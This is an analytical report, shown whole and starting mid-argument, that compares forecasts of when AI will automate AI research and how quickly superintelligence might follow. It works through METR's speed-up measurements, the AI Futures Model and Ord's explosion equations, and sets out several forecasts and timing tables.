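The filtered model leaves the AI Futures Model unchanged but keeps only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. In these simulations, AI's research taste was usually better than in the simple extrapolation, and further automation kept speeding up progress, so SAR came earlier. Adding the requirement of a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 made SAR come later, because many of the simulations it removed had been accelerating even faster.

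Filtering makes the forecast rely on the few simulations with unusual parameter values, because even Kokotajlo's settings gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large before the update. It also can't account for explanations outside the model. If AI is speeding up research because it is more useful for coding than the model allows, filtering will wrongly favor simulations in which AI has better research taste. SAR would then seem closer than it is, because it requires taste as good as that of the top human researchers.

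### What the earlier model may have got wrong

Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong parameter values and wrong modelling choices as explanations, but reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerns coding by AI close to the Automated Coder milestone.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in large part because it assumes less help from AI before coding is fully automated. METR now seems to have found that kind of help at Anthropic. In the model, a shortage of compute for experiments also limits the benefit of such help.

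Before November, most of the changes in the group's dates had come from new estimates about coding. In April the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time of AI's coding time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He had also cut the horizon required for Automated Coder, at an 80 percent success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. Neither change involved the number of AI copies, their speed or their research taste.

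### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

The 1.7-fold figure depends on METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli thinks experiment compute could explain much more of it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, twice the expected amount of experiment compute speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24. If Anthropic had that much, AI and all other causes would account for only about a 1.5-fold speed-up, rather than the full 1.9-fold measured.

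Tadepalli also checks whether the labor uplift is believable by asking what else would have the same value. He had earlier shown that making researchers seven times as fast would be enough to speed up overall progress about 1.6-fold. But if the parallelization exponent, λ, is 0.5, sevenfold speed is worth 49 times as many people, so a company whose AI provided that speed should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers (48 of every 49) to losing its AI. By the same reasoning, it should prefer losing 91 percent of its experiment compute to losing its AI.

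When OpenAI asked its own researchers this kind of question, the median answer was much lower. The median researcher would give up 40 percent of headcount, or 30 percent of their team's compute, to use the best AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this is equivalent to working about 1.3 times as fast, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. He expects the true effect to be somewhat larger, because the comparison leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already gave, and researchers at OpenAI may benefit less than those at Anthropic.

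Another possible cause of Anthropic's acceleration is large-scale reinforcement learning, from which the company may simply have benefited later than OpenAI. A November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that the scores of OpenAI's models began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount, but not until late 2025. Each company has accelerated once, and coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration.

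These objections weaken the filtered model more than the simple extrapolation of research taste. If Anthropic's progress has doubled for any lasting reason, AI's taste will still reach the level of top researchers sooner. But the filtered model adds further acceleration because it assumes AI caused the doubling.

Tom Davidson, who helped build Forethought's simulation, thinks the faster progress is evidence of a stronger feedback loop even if AI labor didn't cause it. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) divides the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Someone who doubts that AI supplied the extra labor has to explain the faster progress by a larger return to effort, which also strengthens the loop. This argument is reasonable if the higher return lasts. But if reinforcement learning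 gave Anthropic a single burst of easy improvements, the faster progress is weak evidence about the return to the next round of research.

The sceptics also have evidence about what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that benchmark-based estimates of the length of task AI completes 80 percent of the time are 33 times too long for the same models in use inside OpenAI and 41 times too long inside Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters would have expected from benchmarks. Long research projects are messier than benchmark tasks, so AI could be further from SAR than its scores suggest. Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, but would be surprised to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028.

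### A forecast without superhuman taste

The simpler model from METR, published in February 2026, gives a median date of late 2032 for AI to automate more than 99 percent of AI research. Its law of progress is

dA/dt = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of software, L is the human staff, C is compute, and f is the automated share. People do only the tasks that AI cannot do, so if 99 percent of research is automated, each remaining task can get 100 times as much human labor. The exponents α and ζ determine how much progress speeds up when labor and compute increase. As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

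The automated share of research tasks follows an S-shaped curve. Kwa assumed that it was between a quarter and half in January 2026. For the share to rise from 50 to 73 percent, the product of software and compute has to grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold. That range is one of the two main sources of uncertainty about the date.

Extra labor has a weak effect in this model. In Kwa's ranges, α is between about 0.1 and 0.35, so even the hundredfold labor gain from automating 99 percent of research makes progress only 1.6 to 5 times as fast. The model also has no separate variable for the speed of AI researchers, and better-than-human research taste adds nothing. Research output is still 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035 in most simulations, because staff and computing power also keep growing. Kwa suspects that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone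 deliberately slows AI down or progress stalls.

METR's later findings at Anthropic are hard to fit into this model. In the main measurement, AI made software progress at least 2.1 times as fast. That would require AI to have automated about 88 percent of research if α is at the top of Kwa's range, or about 97 percent if it is in the middle. Yet AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without help. Either extra labor speeds up research more than Kwa assumed, which would make his forecast date too late, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

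### Forecasters who expected less acceleration

A small survey suggests that many forecasters doubt AI progress would triple in speed even if AI became very good at research. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, how likely it was that some two-year period before 2029 would contain as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. When they were told to assume that AI would outperform people at month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians rose to 20.5 and 18 percent.

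There is good reason to think the probabilities these forecasters gave in the survey were too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. However, forecasters can underestimate what AI can do without underestimating how much it will speed up research.

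### The forecasts compared

Lifland and colleagues used Davidson's toy model as another check. It predicts superintelligence in about a year if software progress can sustain its own acceleration, so they infer that SAR would arrive sometime in 2027. But in Forethought's simulation, progress had about a 58 percent chance of accelerating, and both of Tadepalli's conditions held in 49 percent of draws. If these chances are about right, the one-year forecast applies only around half the time, and the other half needs a separate forecast.

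| Author | Date | Milestone | Forecast | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and the Forecasting Research Institute | 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast for two years | 20 percent (experts) and 8 percent (superforecasters) before 2029 | No shared model; each person judged separately |
| METR | February 2026 | 99 percent of AI research automated | Late 2032 (median) | The automated share grows smoothly, extra labor has a weak effect, and taste beyond the human level adds nothing |
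| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (median) | AI's coding time horizon keeps growing quickly |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 | AI already speeds up progress 1.7-fold, and its research taste keeps improving |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 | Research ability also brings ability in other fields |
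| Davidson's toy model, in Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About a year away | Software progress sustains its own acceleration |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50 percent in 2027 | AI strongly speeds up research, but small differences in acceleration can shift the date a lot |

METR's and the AI Futures Project's forecasts for automated AI research are about five years apart, partly because their models differ and partly because of nine months of new evidence.

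### Changing only the parallelization exponent

To see how long superintelligence might take after full automation, suppose that a lab with fixed hardware turns every improvement in software into more copies. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the standard equation for this case, in which the pace of progress is proportional to A^(1+λ−β), and a way to calculate how long any gain takes by adding up the time needed for each small step. If software starts at a rate that would double it in D months, a gain of G times takes

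(D / ln 2) · (1 − G^(β−λ)) / (λ − β)

months, or D · log₂ G if λ equals β.

Nobody knows how large a gain superintelligence requires. The table uses a million-fold gain, which was Greenblatt's median estimate for the first year after full automation, and sets β at 0.5. In the middle column, D is one month for every λ. In the last column, software was doubling every six months before automation, and the lab then gets 100 times as many researchers, which makes progress 100^λ times as fast.

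| λ | Time if D is one month | Time if 100 times as many researchers set the starting pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.9 years | 13.5 years |
| 0.4 | 3.6 years | 3.4 years |
| 0.5 | 20 months | 12 months |
| 0.6 | 11 months | 4 months |
| 0.7 | 7 months | 7 weeks |

Raising λ from 0.3 to 0.7 shortens the wait from almost nine years to seven months, even when the lab starts at the same pace. The range of waiting times is wider when λ also determines the starting pace. All these values of λ are within the range that forecasters have considered.

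The lab could depend less on λ by making its researchers faster instead of more numerous. If it used every software gain to increase serial speed, and experiments could keep up, λ would no longer matter and the million-fold gain would take about three months in every row of the middle column. The limits on speed described earlier make this unrealistic, but if λ is low, taking even some of the gains as speed would shorten the wait.

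Ability can also change the wait a great deal. Suppose only research taste improves and the number of experiments stays constant. Under Lifland's December estimate of how fast taste rises with effective compute, the same gain would take 33 months, again starting at a pace that doubles software in a month. It would take about 24 months under his August estimate and about 15 under Halstead's August estimate. Lifland's August estimate therefore implies a wait nine months longer than Halstead's, even though the two differ by far less than forecasters' values of λ do.

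The shortest times in the table are too short, because improvements do not reach the AI researchers instantly. Ord calls the time one cycle of a feedback loop takes its generation time. It ranges from seconds for better software around a finished model, to months for a new main training run, to decades for a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology. If the AI workforce benefits from better software only once a month and λ is 0.7, the seven months in the middle column become about ten, and the seven weeks in the last column become more than four months. With λ at 0.3, the same delay adds only about two months to the nine years.

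Ord expects growth during an explosion to accelerate while the loop gets shorter, continue at a steady but much faster rate once the loop cannot get any shorter, and finally level off near some limit. His equation for copies assumes the AI's ability stays constant, so he calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labor explosion. Because a lab could also choose to make its AI smarter, he regards the model as something of a lower bound on what might happen, though it leaves out the experiments that could slow the lab down.

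### Which date depends more on the tradeoff?

The tradeoff between speed and capability affects the time from automated research to superintelligence more than it affects the date when research is automated. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis for METR, the date of 99 percent automation changed most with β and with the amount of progress needed to automate more tasks. The relative importance of labor and compute had only a modest effect, because both were growing quickly. Until AI can do most of the research, much of the progress comes from growth in human staff and computing power, so errors in assumptions about how AI copies combine have less time to compound.

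The tradeoff does affect the earlier date if enough copies can make up for limited ability. A company might then automate its research with huge numbers of AI systems that are worse than its best people. If copies cannot replace good judgment, the company has to wait until AI's research taste matches that of the best human researchers. At the end of 2025, this possible wait was one reason to expect a gap between Automated Coder and SAR. The wait could delay automation by months or years, but it cannot explain a difference as large as the one between the first and last rows of the table.

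The new evidence also tells us more about when AI will automate AI research than about what happens afterward. Davidson greatly changed his estimate of that date, but only moderately changed his estimate of the chance that progress will then keep accelerating. He considers a twofold speed-up enough to rule out the view that a shortage of compute already prevents extra labor from helping much. It does not rule out the possibility that a shortage appears later, or that algorithms work only in ever larger training runs. He still thinks an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable.

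Better measurements before full automation may not settle this. Ord points out that a finite period of growth can't show whether a process will eventually explode. Progress that speeds up every month may or may not be approaching infinity, and it could stop speeding up when the loop reaches its minimum length.

Two forecasters who agree completely about the next year could therefore still disagree about the next decade. Suppose both expect full automation in September 2027, with software improving fast enough to double in a month. A forecaster who thinks λ is 0.7 would expect the million-fold gain in April 2028, while one who thinks it is 0.3 would expect it in August 2036. The later date assumes that the lab gets no new chips for nine years. With more chips the gain would come sooner, but the forecaster would then be relying on hardware rather than on a software intelligence explosion.
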